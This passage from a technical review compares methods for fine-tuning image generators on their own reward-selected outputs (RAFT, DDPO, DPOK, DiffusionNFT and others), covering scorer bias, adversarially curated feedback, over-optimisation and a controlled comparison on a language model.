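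A second reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the classes' shares became more unequal from round to round. Three repeats gave similar curves. When real images made up two thirds of the training set, the shares stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose before levelling off.

Individual images did not seem to get worse. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, increased in all three tests. FID rose sharply without real data, but Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the unequal classes. Checking images one at a time in each round could therefore have missed that whole classes were becoming rare.

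These experiments did not retrain a text-to-image model, where prompts would change the result. A user who asks for a frog won't get an airplane just because the scorer rates airplanes higher. But the scorer's bias could still affect whatever the prompt doesn't specify, such as the frog's colour, the background or a person's apparent age.

### Malicious users

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied what happens when a rival company pays some users to pick bad images. They show that genuine users' choices raise the mean of exp(reward) in proportion to its variance. The malicious choices add a term proportional to the covariance between the two groups' values of exp(reward), which measures whether the groups tend to like the same images. The model still improves if this covariance is positive, but may not if it is negative.

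One test used a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, with 25,000 of 50,000 images selected per round. The simulated users ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, with airplanes first and automobiles second. An attack reversed the preference in 20% of the image pairs used to learn the users' taste. When the reversed pairs were chosen at random, the model still made a reasonable number of airplanes and automobiles. When an algorithm chose them, the model drifted towards the three least-liked classes, and the average reward fell from round to round.

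Wei and Zhang then mixed in several proportions of real images, which pulled the class shares back towards those of CIFAR-10 but did not restore the users' preferences. Real data can stop a model from drifting far, but it contains no information about which images users like.

A reward model with a consistent error could do similar damage without an attacker. Random mistakes in 20% of comparisons mostly weaken selection, but the same number of mistakes in one direction can change what kind of images the generator ends up producing after repeated retraining.

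### Tastes that follow the model

People may also come to like what they often see. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) shifted simulated users' taste 1% of the way towards the model's average output after each round. In their theory, a loop without reference data can settle on any image that starts with a large enough advantage, because the users' taste shifts to match it.

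The CIFAR-10 experiments selected 5,000 of 10,000 images per round for 20 rounds. With an initial preference for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%, and with an initial preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. Fixed preferences would probably have led to the same dominant classes, so these runs are weak evidence that changing preferences matter. Varying the speed of adaptation mainly changed how fast the preference moved.

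With 90% real images, the class shares stayed close to equal from either starting point. At the experiment's settings, the formula in the proof of a single end point would require curated images to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula assumes the worst case, so the experiment is the better guide here.

The researchers also tried to use less reference data by choosing it more carefully. They aimed to keep each of four classes above 8%, with rarer classes costing more to collect. The table shows the results after 20 rounds.

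| Reference images | Share of training data | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 50% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 41,000 |
| Equal classes | 80% | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% | 65,600 |
| Chosen for the goal | 33% | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% | 44,043 |

The chosen set reached the goal with a third of the training data because nearly all of the set came from the four protected classes. This approach only works for features that someone has thought to protect, so it would not cover an unexpected flaw, such as a new kind of distorted hand.

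### Evidence from text-to-image models

Results on text-to-image models confirm that selection can favour bad pictures. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* reports how often reward models score a good image above a bad one for the same prompt. Three people labelled each of 27,500 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a good or bad match for its prompt. On prompts that specified a number of objects, BLIP-2 scored the good image higher 57% of the time, CLIP 60%, ImageReward 66% and PickScore 73%, where guessing would give 50%.

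They also ran one round of selection and training. For each of 30 prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 100 images, and the model was trained on the top 10, weighted by reward. Depending on the reward model, the results included missing objects, wrong counts and unrequested objects. Too much training worsened both picture quality and how well the images matched the prompt. This shows over-optimisation within one round, on a fixed set of selected images, so it gives little evidence about what a second selection would add.

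Reinforcement learning experiments show the effects of longer training, although they don't work by selecting a training set. Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds images piece by piece instead of by denoising, for about 3,000 steps. With HPS as the reward, colours became oversaturated, and the measured scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Using an object detector as the reward led to simpler scenes with the objects in the centre. Duplicated limbs and distorted objects appeared with every reward they tried.

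Flaws don't always grow steadily. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes random changes of style and grid-like noise that faded in and out during training. At epochs 670 and 1,000, images for most prompts had a simple cartoon look. Noise that comes and goes fits unstable training better than a constant preference in the reward, which should push images in one direction.

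Studies that retrain over several rounds mostly track overall scores. *OSPO* (2025) reports that prompt alignment improved most in the first iteration and kept improving afterwards, but it trains on pairs of better and worse images and does not track artifacts. DreamSync's held-out scores rose over three rounds, while RAFT's fell on Stable Diffusion 3. In either case, a particular flaw could have grown or shrunk without the scores showing it.

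None of these studies isolates how much a flaw builds up with each round. Doing so would require counting a specific flaw, such as extra fingers, in the candidates, the selected images and the new model's output after every round, ideally with a control that selects images at random. The doubling example shows what can happen, but the actual growth rate could be much lower.

### Inspecting the selected images

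Dong and colleagues argued that RAFT makes reward errors easier to catch, because people can inspect the selected outputs before the model trains on them. Inspection caught the stray emoji in their language experiment. This is an advantage over methods that pass reward gradients directly into the generator.

Inspection can keep a flaw from building up even if it misses some flawed images. If selection doubles a flaw's odds, removing half of the flawed images selected cancels the increase, and removing more makes the flaw rarer than it was before selection. With 2,000 selected images per round, a few people could check them all for an obvious flaw.

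People can only act on a flaw if they notice it. If 2% of the best-scoring images have the flaw, someone who looks at 50 of them has a 64% chance of seeing at least one example. But one flawed image doesn't show that selection favours the flaw. Reliably telling a 2% rate among the best-scoring images from a 1% rate among all candidates takes about 2,300 images from each group.

Some errors are also invisible in any single image. Every airplane in the CIFAR-10 experiment could have been a good one, and each portrait could look normal despite a shift in skin tone like the one Abdel Magid and colleagues measured. Automatically counting classes, colours or apparent skin tones in the candidates and the selected images, then comparing the two, would catch such changes earlier, but only in the features counted.

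### Better scores and more judges

The team behind *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* also proposed a way to correct the reward itself, called TextNorm. It compares the image's score for its own prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts:

calibrated reward = exp(score for the prompt ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over the prompt and the alternatives

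For the prompt "two dogs", the alternatives might be "three dogs" and "two cats". If an image scores nearly as well for "three dogs", the scorer probably can't distinguish the two counts, and the calibrated reward is low. If a style raises the score for every prompt by the same amount, the increase cancels out. This protects against one common way of exploiting a scorer, but the reward therefore doesn't measure beauty.

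The full version averages the calibrated rewards of ImageReward and PickScore, and for some prompts subtracts a penalty when they disagree. On counting prompts, it scored the good image higher 81% of the time, compared with 73% for PickScore alone. Across the whole benchmark, calibration raised PickScore's accuracy from 76% to 78%, and adding ImageReward raised it to 82%. Using random wrong prompts lowered accuracy to 64%, so the wrong prompts must be close to the right one.

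After the round of training on the top 10 of 100 images, human raters preferred TextNorm's model for alignment about twice as often as the comparison models, and picture quality was similar. The researchers had lightly tuned TextNorm on the benchmark that supplied the training prompts, so it may do less well elsewhere. Reinforcement learning improved alignment more but lowered picture quality. The researchers suspect the tuning labels caused this drop, because annotators had mainly judged alignment.

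Adding judges helps most when they measure different things. Hong and colleagues built an extra reward that detects artifacts by giving a vision-language model an automatically refined question and about 200 example images. It picked the clean image in 80% of their test pairs, compared with at most 68% for the existing scorers. The table shows the larger Janus-Pro model's results on WISE, as judged by GPT-4o.

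| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and artifact reward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPS alone made the images prettier but less realistic. Adding the detector reversed the loss of realism. The artifact reward improved realism much more, but somewhat reduced aesthetic quality. The model trained with HPS and the detector still produced distorted objects, because neither reward measures distortion.

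The way the judges' scores are combined also matters. In one setup in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, the goal that was easiest to quantify tended to dominate the overall assessment, and the vaguer goals had little influence on training. Separate minimum scores, like DreamSync's two thresholds, should make it harder for a high score on one goal to hide a failure on another.

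### Stopping early

Early stopping limits how many times a flaw can multiply. In the doubling example, stopping after four rounds leaves its rate at 14% instead of 91%, though that is still 14 times the original rate.

In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) used this remedy on a generator at Apple, which they trained with reward gradients from HPSv2, a version of HPS. They noticed that the scorer sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so they stopped training early, and they report fewer structural artifacts as a result. Compared with the model before reward training, GenEval rose from 79.0 to 82.9 and PickScore from 21.5 to 22.1, though neither was part of the training reward. FID worsened from 22.5 to 32.2, which they attribute to the change in the kind of images the model makes. They give no scores for a longer run, so the benefit of stopping early is hard to judge.

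The measure used to decide when to stop training should be separate from the one used to train. The TextNorm experiments used each reward model both to train the generator and to pick the checkpoint, so a poor reward model could harm both steps. A separate scorer helps only if it can detect the flaws the first one misses. Several common scorers fail to detect malformed hands, so a small set of human ratings after each round would be safer for that flaw.

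## Comparisons with methods that also learn from the rejected images

Best-of-8 generates and scores eight images, then trains only on the best one. Each of the other seven takes just as much computation, and their scores show what the model gets wrong, but they aren't used for training. GRAFT's strictest rule discarded 99 of every 100 images. Reinforcement learning and preference methods also train on rejected images, making the model less likely to produce them.

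### What a bad image can teach

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning method for language models, generates a group of outputs for one prompt and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

For four images with rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the GRPO advantages are 1.1, 0.7, −0.4 and −1.5. Training makes the first two images more likely and the last two less likely, whereas best-of-4 would train on the first alone. If all four images fail with the same score, GRPO changes nothing, but best-of-4 still trains on one of them.

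DDPO and Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow-matching models, adjust the probabilities of single denoising steps instead of whole outputs. Preference methods such as Diffusion-DPO work on pairs of images and try to increase

log(new ÷ old probability of the better image) − log(new ÷ old probability of the worse image)

Only the gap counts. The better image can become less likely too, as long as the worse one falls further.

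Suppose that for the prompt "two dogs" a model draws two dogs on grass 30% of the time, two dogs on a beach 10% of the time and a single dog 60% of the time. A batch contains one grass picture and one picture of a single dog. A selection update makes the grass picture more likely and takes probability from the other outcomes in proportion to their current probabilities, while a penalty update makes the single dog less likely and shares the freed probability among the others in the same way.

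| Kind of picture | Before | After rewarding the grass picture | After penalising the single dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs on grass | 30% | 50% | 43% |
| Two dogs on a beach | 10% | 7% | 14% |
| One dog | 60% | 43% | 43% |

Both updates raise the success rate from 40% to 57%. But the beach pictures, which were correct but missing from the batch, are twice as common after the penalty as after the other update. GRPO would apply both updates at once.

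The penalty is also risky because the probability it takes from rejected images goes to all the images that weren't in the batch, including ones worse than the single dog. A real network won't distribute that probability in neat proportions. Selection at least moves the model towards an actual image that scored well.

The difference also disappears when the model's probabilities are exact and every update uses fresh samples. Weighting images by their reward then gives the same expected update as weighting them by their reward minus the average reward, because probabilities must sum to one and an equal push to make every image more likely cancels out. Rejected images therefore matter mainly when batches are small, when training reuses old images, or when the loss only approximates the probability. Most of the loops in the earlier experiments meet all three conditions.

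### DDPO against weighting, in 2023

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with repeated weighting and repeated filtering, which performed about as well as each other in their experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.4. DDPO subtracted a running average of each prompt's rewards from each image's reward, so training made images that scored below the average less likely. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached clearly higher rewards than both alternatives, whether the goal was small files, large files or a high aesthetic score.

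Black and colleagues attribute DDPO's lead over weighting to its use of exact step probabilities instead of a bound. They do not attribute the lead to the rejected images, and the methods differed in other ways that could explain it.

DDPO generated 256 images per round and the weighted methods generated 10,000, so after 50,000 images DDPO had refreshed its data about 195 times and the weighted methods five times. DDPO also trained on all 50 denoising steps of every image. The weighted methods made 400 updates per round with 128 images each, or about five training examples per generated image. DDPO therefore trained on about ten times as many examples per generated image, a difference that doesn't appear in a chart plotted against the number of scored images.

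Black and colleagues tested part of this objection by running reward weighting in smaller, more frequent rounds. Each round kept its 400 updates, so this also meant more training per image. More frequent rounds helped up to a point and then made results worse, and no setting matched DDPO's final reward. This is decent evidence that refresh rate alone doesn't explain the gap. It is less clear why very frequent rounds made results worse, but overfitting is a possible cause. With 1,000 images per round, for example, the model would see each image about 51 times before getting new ones.

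Black and colleagues also found a problem that could affect any method that repeats selection and training. Classifier-free guidance needs predictions with and without the prompt, but ordinary fine-tuning on selected images trains only the prediction with the prompt. With the filtered method, results rapidly deteriorated after the first round. Black and colleagues suspect that the guidance strength no longer suited the changed model, so the next round's images were worse, and training on them increased the mismatch. They fixed this by also using the guided prediction during training, which made no difference in a single round but was essential for later ones. If results get worse in the second round, the cause may therefore be guidance rather than selection.

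Penalising bad images did not stop DDPO from exploiting its rewards. When the reward favoured large files, the pictures eventually turned into noise. When a vision-language model scored images for prompts such as "six turtles", the generator learned to write text resembling the number in the picture, in one case "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. Black and colleagues chose by eye the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

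### DPOK against supervised training

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *DPOK* at almost the same time. (Ying Fan, the first author, is not the Fan who developed ORW-CFM-W2.) They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with one prompt per model. The four prompts asked for a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, a group of four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. DPOK uses a policy gradient with a KL penalty. The supervised method weighted each image by its reward and included a term to keep the model near the original. Each method used 20,000 images per prompt.

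DPOK reached a higher ImageReward score than supervised fine-tuning on all four prompts. Eight raters compared sets of four images from the two methods and on average preferred DPOK's for both alignment and quality. The supervised models often produced oversaturated pictures, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Poor tuning of the supervised model is unlikely to explain the result. Fan and colleagues tried four learning rates and four penalty strengths for it, and it trained on far more examples than DPOK did (8,000 batches of 128 against 10,000 batches of 32). A more serious problem is that the supervised model trained on a fixed set of images from the original model, while DPOK drew ten new images at a time, refreshing its data 2,000 times. Fan and colleagues give this as the main reason for the result. Supervised training can only imitate good images that the original model already makes,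 whereas DPOK scores and penalises the current model's images. The experiment therefore tests the effect of fresh data at least as much as the effect of learning from failures.

ImageReward gives many poor images a negative score, and DPOK makes those images less likely. The supervised method set negative weights to zero. Without this step, its training could fail because the denoising loss is a squared error, and with a negative weight it keeps falling without limit as the prediction gets worse. Ordinary training therefore can't learn from bad images just by giving them negative weights.

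In the other test, Fan and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward from a partly denoised image and subtracted its prediction from the actual reward. Training then makes the model less likely to produce an image that scores below the prediction, even if the score is positive. For "A dog on the moon", this raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51 without lowering the aesthetic score. On average the subtraction shouldn't change the direction of training, so the improvement presumably came from less noisy updates. The effect is large but was measured on only one prompt.

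### Real user prompts

The result least favorable to the selection loop comes from Xu and colleagues, who developed ImageReward. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 in several ways with ImageReward as the scorer, then had people rank the pictures for 466 prompts from real users and 90 designed to be difficult. The table shows how often people preferred each model to the original.

| Method | User prompts | Difficult prompts |
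|---|---|---|
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Best and worst images, with labels | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |

ReFL is Xu and colleagues' own method. It stops at a randomly chosen late denoising step, predicts the finished image and passes ImageReward's gradient back into the generator. The method in the row above ReFL trains on the best images as usual and on the worst ones with "Weird image." added to the prompt. It takes little compute because it learns from rejected images with the ordinary denoising loss, and it beat one round of RAFT in 54% of direct comparisons. It also trained on 20,000 real images, so its advantage may not come from the labels.

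Xu and colleagues explain that RAFT depends on what the generator can already do. For a hard prompt, even the best of ten images may be bad, and RAFT trains on it anyway. DreamSync's results support this explanation, since it dropped prompts with no passing image and its held-out scores rose over three rounds. Xu and colleagues also argue that reward weighting never fully removes the influence of poor images, because every weight lies between 0 and 1.

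Their reimplementation of reward weighting made that problem much worse, because it mapped the lowest reward in the set to 0 and the highest to 1. ImageReward scores are roughly normally distributed, so 20,000 of them would span about four standard deviations on each side of the mean. An image one standard deviation above average would then get only 1.25 times the weight of an average one. This is close to training on all the images equally, and the weighted model lost to the original. So training on the generator's own images probably did damage in itself under these settings. One round of RAFT beat the weighted model in 68% of direct comparisons, which suggests that selection made up for some of the damage.

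All methods used the same learning rate and a single pass over the data, but settings that suit ReFL may not suit RAFT. The fall in later rounds also resembles the guidance problem that Black and colleagues described. The result shows that a plain RAFT loop can fail badly on varied prompts, though a more careful one might not.

ReFL improved scores less than half as much as best-of-64 search did. In a separate test on user prompts, the mean ImageReward score was 0.11 for single images from the original model, 1.34 for its best-of-64 images and 0.61 for single images after ReFL, so ReFL achieved 41% of the improvement from search. On the difficult prompts, it achieved 24%. People preferred the best-of-64 images to ordinary ones in 73% of comparisons, and ReFL's images to ordinary ones in 58%.

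### DiffusionNFT: training away from bad images

A way around the runaway loss that troubled DPOK's supervised baseline appeared in September 2025. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, train on finished images with something close to the ordinary loss, but use the bad images as well. Each image receives a grade r between 0 and 1, and an image with the average reward for its prompt gets 0.5. The loss for each image is

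r × (new prediction − target)² + (1 − r) × (mirrored prediction − target)²

where, at the simplest setting,

mirrored prediction = 2 × old prediction − new prediction

The mirrored prediction is as far from the old prediction as the new one is, but in the opposite direction. Moving the mirrored prediction towards the bad images therefore moves the new prediction away from them. Both weights are positive, so the loss can't decrease without limit.

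Suppose the old model's prediction at some point is 10, and one in ten of the images it could lead to is good. If the good images have a target of 12, the bad ones must average about 9.8. Training on the good images alone would eventually move the prediction to 12, whereas DiffusionNFT's loss is lowest at 10.4. If nine in ten were good, with the same target of 12, the loss would be lowest at 13.6, which is past the target. DiffusionNFT therefore takes longer steps where good images are more common. The steps always point towards the good images because the ideal predictions for good, original and bad images lie on one straight line. *DiffusionART* (2026) identifies this straight-line relationship as the method's motivation.

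Zheng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance. With GenEval's own checks as the reward, the model's GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 rounds. Flow-GRPO, which used guidance, took more than 5,000 rounds to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

They then trained one model on five rewards and tested it with three scorers not used in training. ImageReward rose to 1.49, compared with 0.85 for the original model with guidance, the aesthetic score rose from 5.36 to 6.01, and the third score also improved. These held-out results are better than those of any selection loop in the earlier experiments on this family of models, although five rewards together are harder to exploit than one.

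When Zheng and colleagues removed the second term of the loss, which learns from negatives, rewards collapsed almost instantly. They point out that in language models, by contrast, training only on accepted answers remains a strong baseline.

The collapse is hard to reconcile with the results of DreamSync, GRAFT and online reward weighting, which all improved their models by training only on positive examples. One reason may be that the first term alone selects images poorly. An average image keeps half the weight of a perfect one, so the model trains heavily on its own mediocre images, which in this case were generated without guidance. Zheng and colleagues did not test a strict filter, such as keeping only the best two images from each group of 24, so their result shows that DiffusionNFT needs its negative term but not that every training loop needs one.

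How quickly the sampling model was updated also mattered. Always sampling from the newest model gave fast early progress and then collapse, while updating the sampling model very slowly was stable but took too long. The best schedule kept the sampling model close to the newest one at first and let it lag further behind later. Su and colleagues' tests of how often to update the teacher were consistent with this.

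### Centered Reward Distillation: how far to push

DiffusionNFT gives the direction in which to change the model, but not how far to change it. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (March 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues proposed a loss that gives both. It starts from HIVE's formula, in which log(new probability ÷ old probability) equals reward ÷ T minus a constant.

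Nobody can calculate the constant, but it is the same for every image of one prompt, so it cancels when the method subtracts the group's average from both sides. This leaves a target for each image relative to the others. If two images score 0.9 and 0.5 and T is 0.2, the better one's probability relative to the worse one should rise by a factor of exp(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or about 7.4. Training penalises both larger and smaller changes. The method estimates the probabilities from the change in denoising loss, so it can only approximately measure how far the model is from the exact target.

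The "old" model in this formula changes during training, so preferences can still compound from round to round. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for distance from the original model with guidance switched on. When they let the old model change too fast in a test that used text accuracy as the reward, the pictures became plain words on flat backgrounds.

The table shows their main results for that reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The last three columns are held-out scores on other prompts.

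| Model | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with guidance | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | 4.89 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.92 | 5.33 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

DiffusionNFT was a little more accurate but seemed to make the pictures much worse, largely because it trains and samples without guidance. Zheng and colleagues measured the original model without guidance at −0.58 on ImageReward and 20.51 on PickScore, and training on text changed the held-out scores much less from that starting point than from the guided original. Centered Reward Distillation also samples without guidance, but its penalty teaches the model to imitate the guided original. Some of its advantage on the held-out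 scores probably comes from that penalty rather than from the centred loss. The KL penalty made a clear difference for Flow-GRPO, where the two rows share a method.

With GenEval as the reward, Centered Reward Distillation reached 0.93 and was the only method in the comparison to raise the aesthetic score above the original model's, from 5.39 to 5.44. Flow-GRPO without a penalty reached 0.95, but its aesthetic score fell to 4.93. Methods that use rejected images can over-optimise as badly as selection does unless they are anchored to the original model.

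Zhu and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a model trained only on selected images. The closest comparison is still Ban and colleagues' rerun of DreamSync, where reinforcement learning with the same two scorers gained more than the loop on both generators. Older results favor training on selected images. RAFT was much faster than DDPO at repairing small images, and DDPO fell below the original model in GRAFT's tests. Policy-gradient methods have improved a great deal since DDPO, so Ban and colleagues' comparison deserves more weight. It doesn't show why reinforcement learning gained more, though, because the two methods differed in more than their use of rejected images.

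### A controlled test on language models

The cleanest comparison so far used a small language model rather than an image generator. In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems that require filtering and transforming a range of whole numbers, then computing a single result, such as a count or a median. A program checked each answer exactly. Chaudhry ran GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning three times each, with the same prompts and checker, and fixed the main predictions and the standard for success before training.

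The main comparison used 73 prompts that the original model sometimes answered correctly. Rejection sampling drew 192 answers per prompt from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for several passes. GRPO drew eight answers at a time from the current model over 300 steps and learned from both correct and incorrect ones.

| Model | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Original | 67.3% |
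| Rejection sampling, one round | 66.9% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 70.1% |
| GRPO | 77.8% |

GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than a single round of rejection sampling, and using three rounds narrowed the gap by 3.2 points. The tuning favoured rejection sampling, because Chaudhry tried nine configurations of it on each set of prompts but only one of GRPO, adapted from a published recipe. GRPO sampled more answers in this comparison (19,200 against 14,016), but it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other prompt sets where both methods sampled the same number.

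Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. With a training set of mixed difficulty, it raised accuracy on them from 29% to 58%, while no version of single-round rejection sampling got above 30%. Rejection sampling had kept every correct answer, which filled its training set with easy problems, and only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers came from hard ones. A cap on the number of answers per prompt might have narrowed the gap. RAFT has such a cap, since it keeps only one winner per prompt.

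The accuracies in the table are for the model's most likely answer. Results for randomly sampled answers allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain from making many attempts each method retains in a single attempt. The original model got 42.5% right with one attempt, and with 64 attempts it solved 98% of a subset of 100 problems at least once. Single-round rejection sampling raised one-attempt accuracy to between 51% and 54%, retaining about a fifth of that gain, and GRPO raised it to between 70% and 77%, retaining at least half. Even a fifth may be too high for rejection sampling, because a control that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 60%.

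Chaudhry does not credit the wrong answers with the whole difference, because GRPO also refreshed its data 300 times instead of three and used a larger learning rate. The 3.2-point gap is also uncertain, since running the same model on another machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Other language-model studies that Chaudhry cites found a smaller gap or none. Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported that RAFT was competitive with GRPO when it drew new answers at every step, and they attributed GRPO's main advantage to dropping prompts where every answer was wrong. Xinyu Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding correct answers alone raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the success rate over many attempts, while penalising wrong answers alone often matched GRPO. The lower success rate over many attempts resembles the two-dogs example, where the beach pictures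 disappear when the model learns only from its successes.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 10.9 points would carry over to an image generator. The checker in Chaudhry's experiment is never wrong about a number, so stronger optimisation can only help. An image scorer makes mistakes, and a method that learns faster from its scores will also learn those mistakes faster. Penalising rejected images could even teach the generator to avoid good pictures that the scorer underrates. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer is also well defined for a language model, while methods for diffusion models have to approximate it.

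The collapse in DiffusionNFT's test suggests that the approximation could also make rejected images more important for image generators. Settling this would require training the same generator twice, with the same prompts, images, scorer and refresh rate. One run would train only on the best images of each group, the other would also train away from the worst, and people would judge the results.
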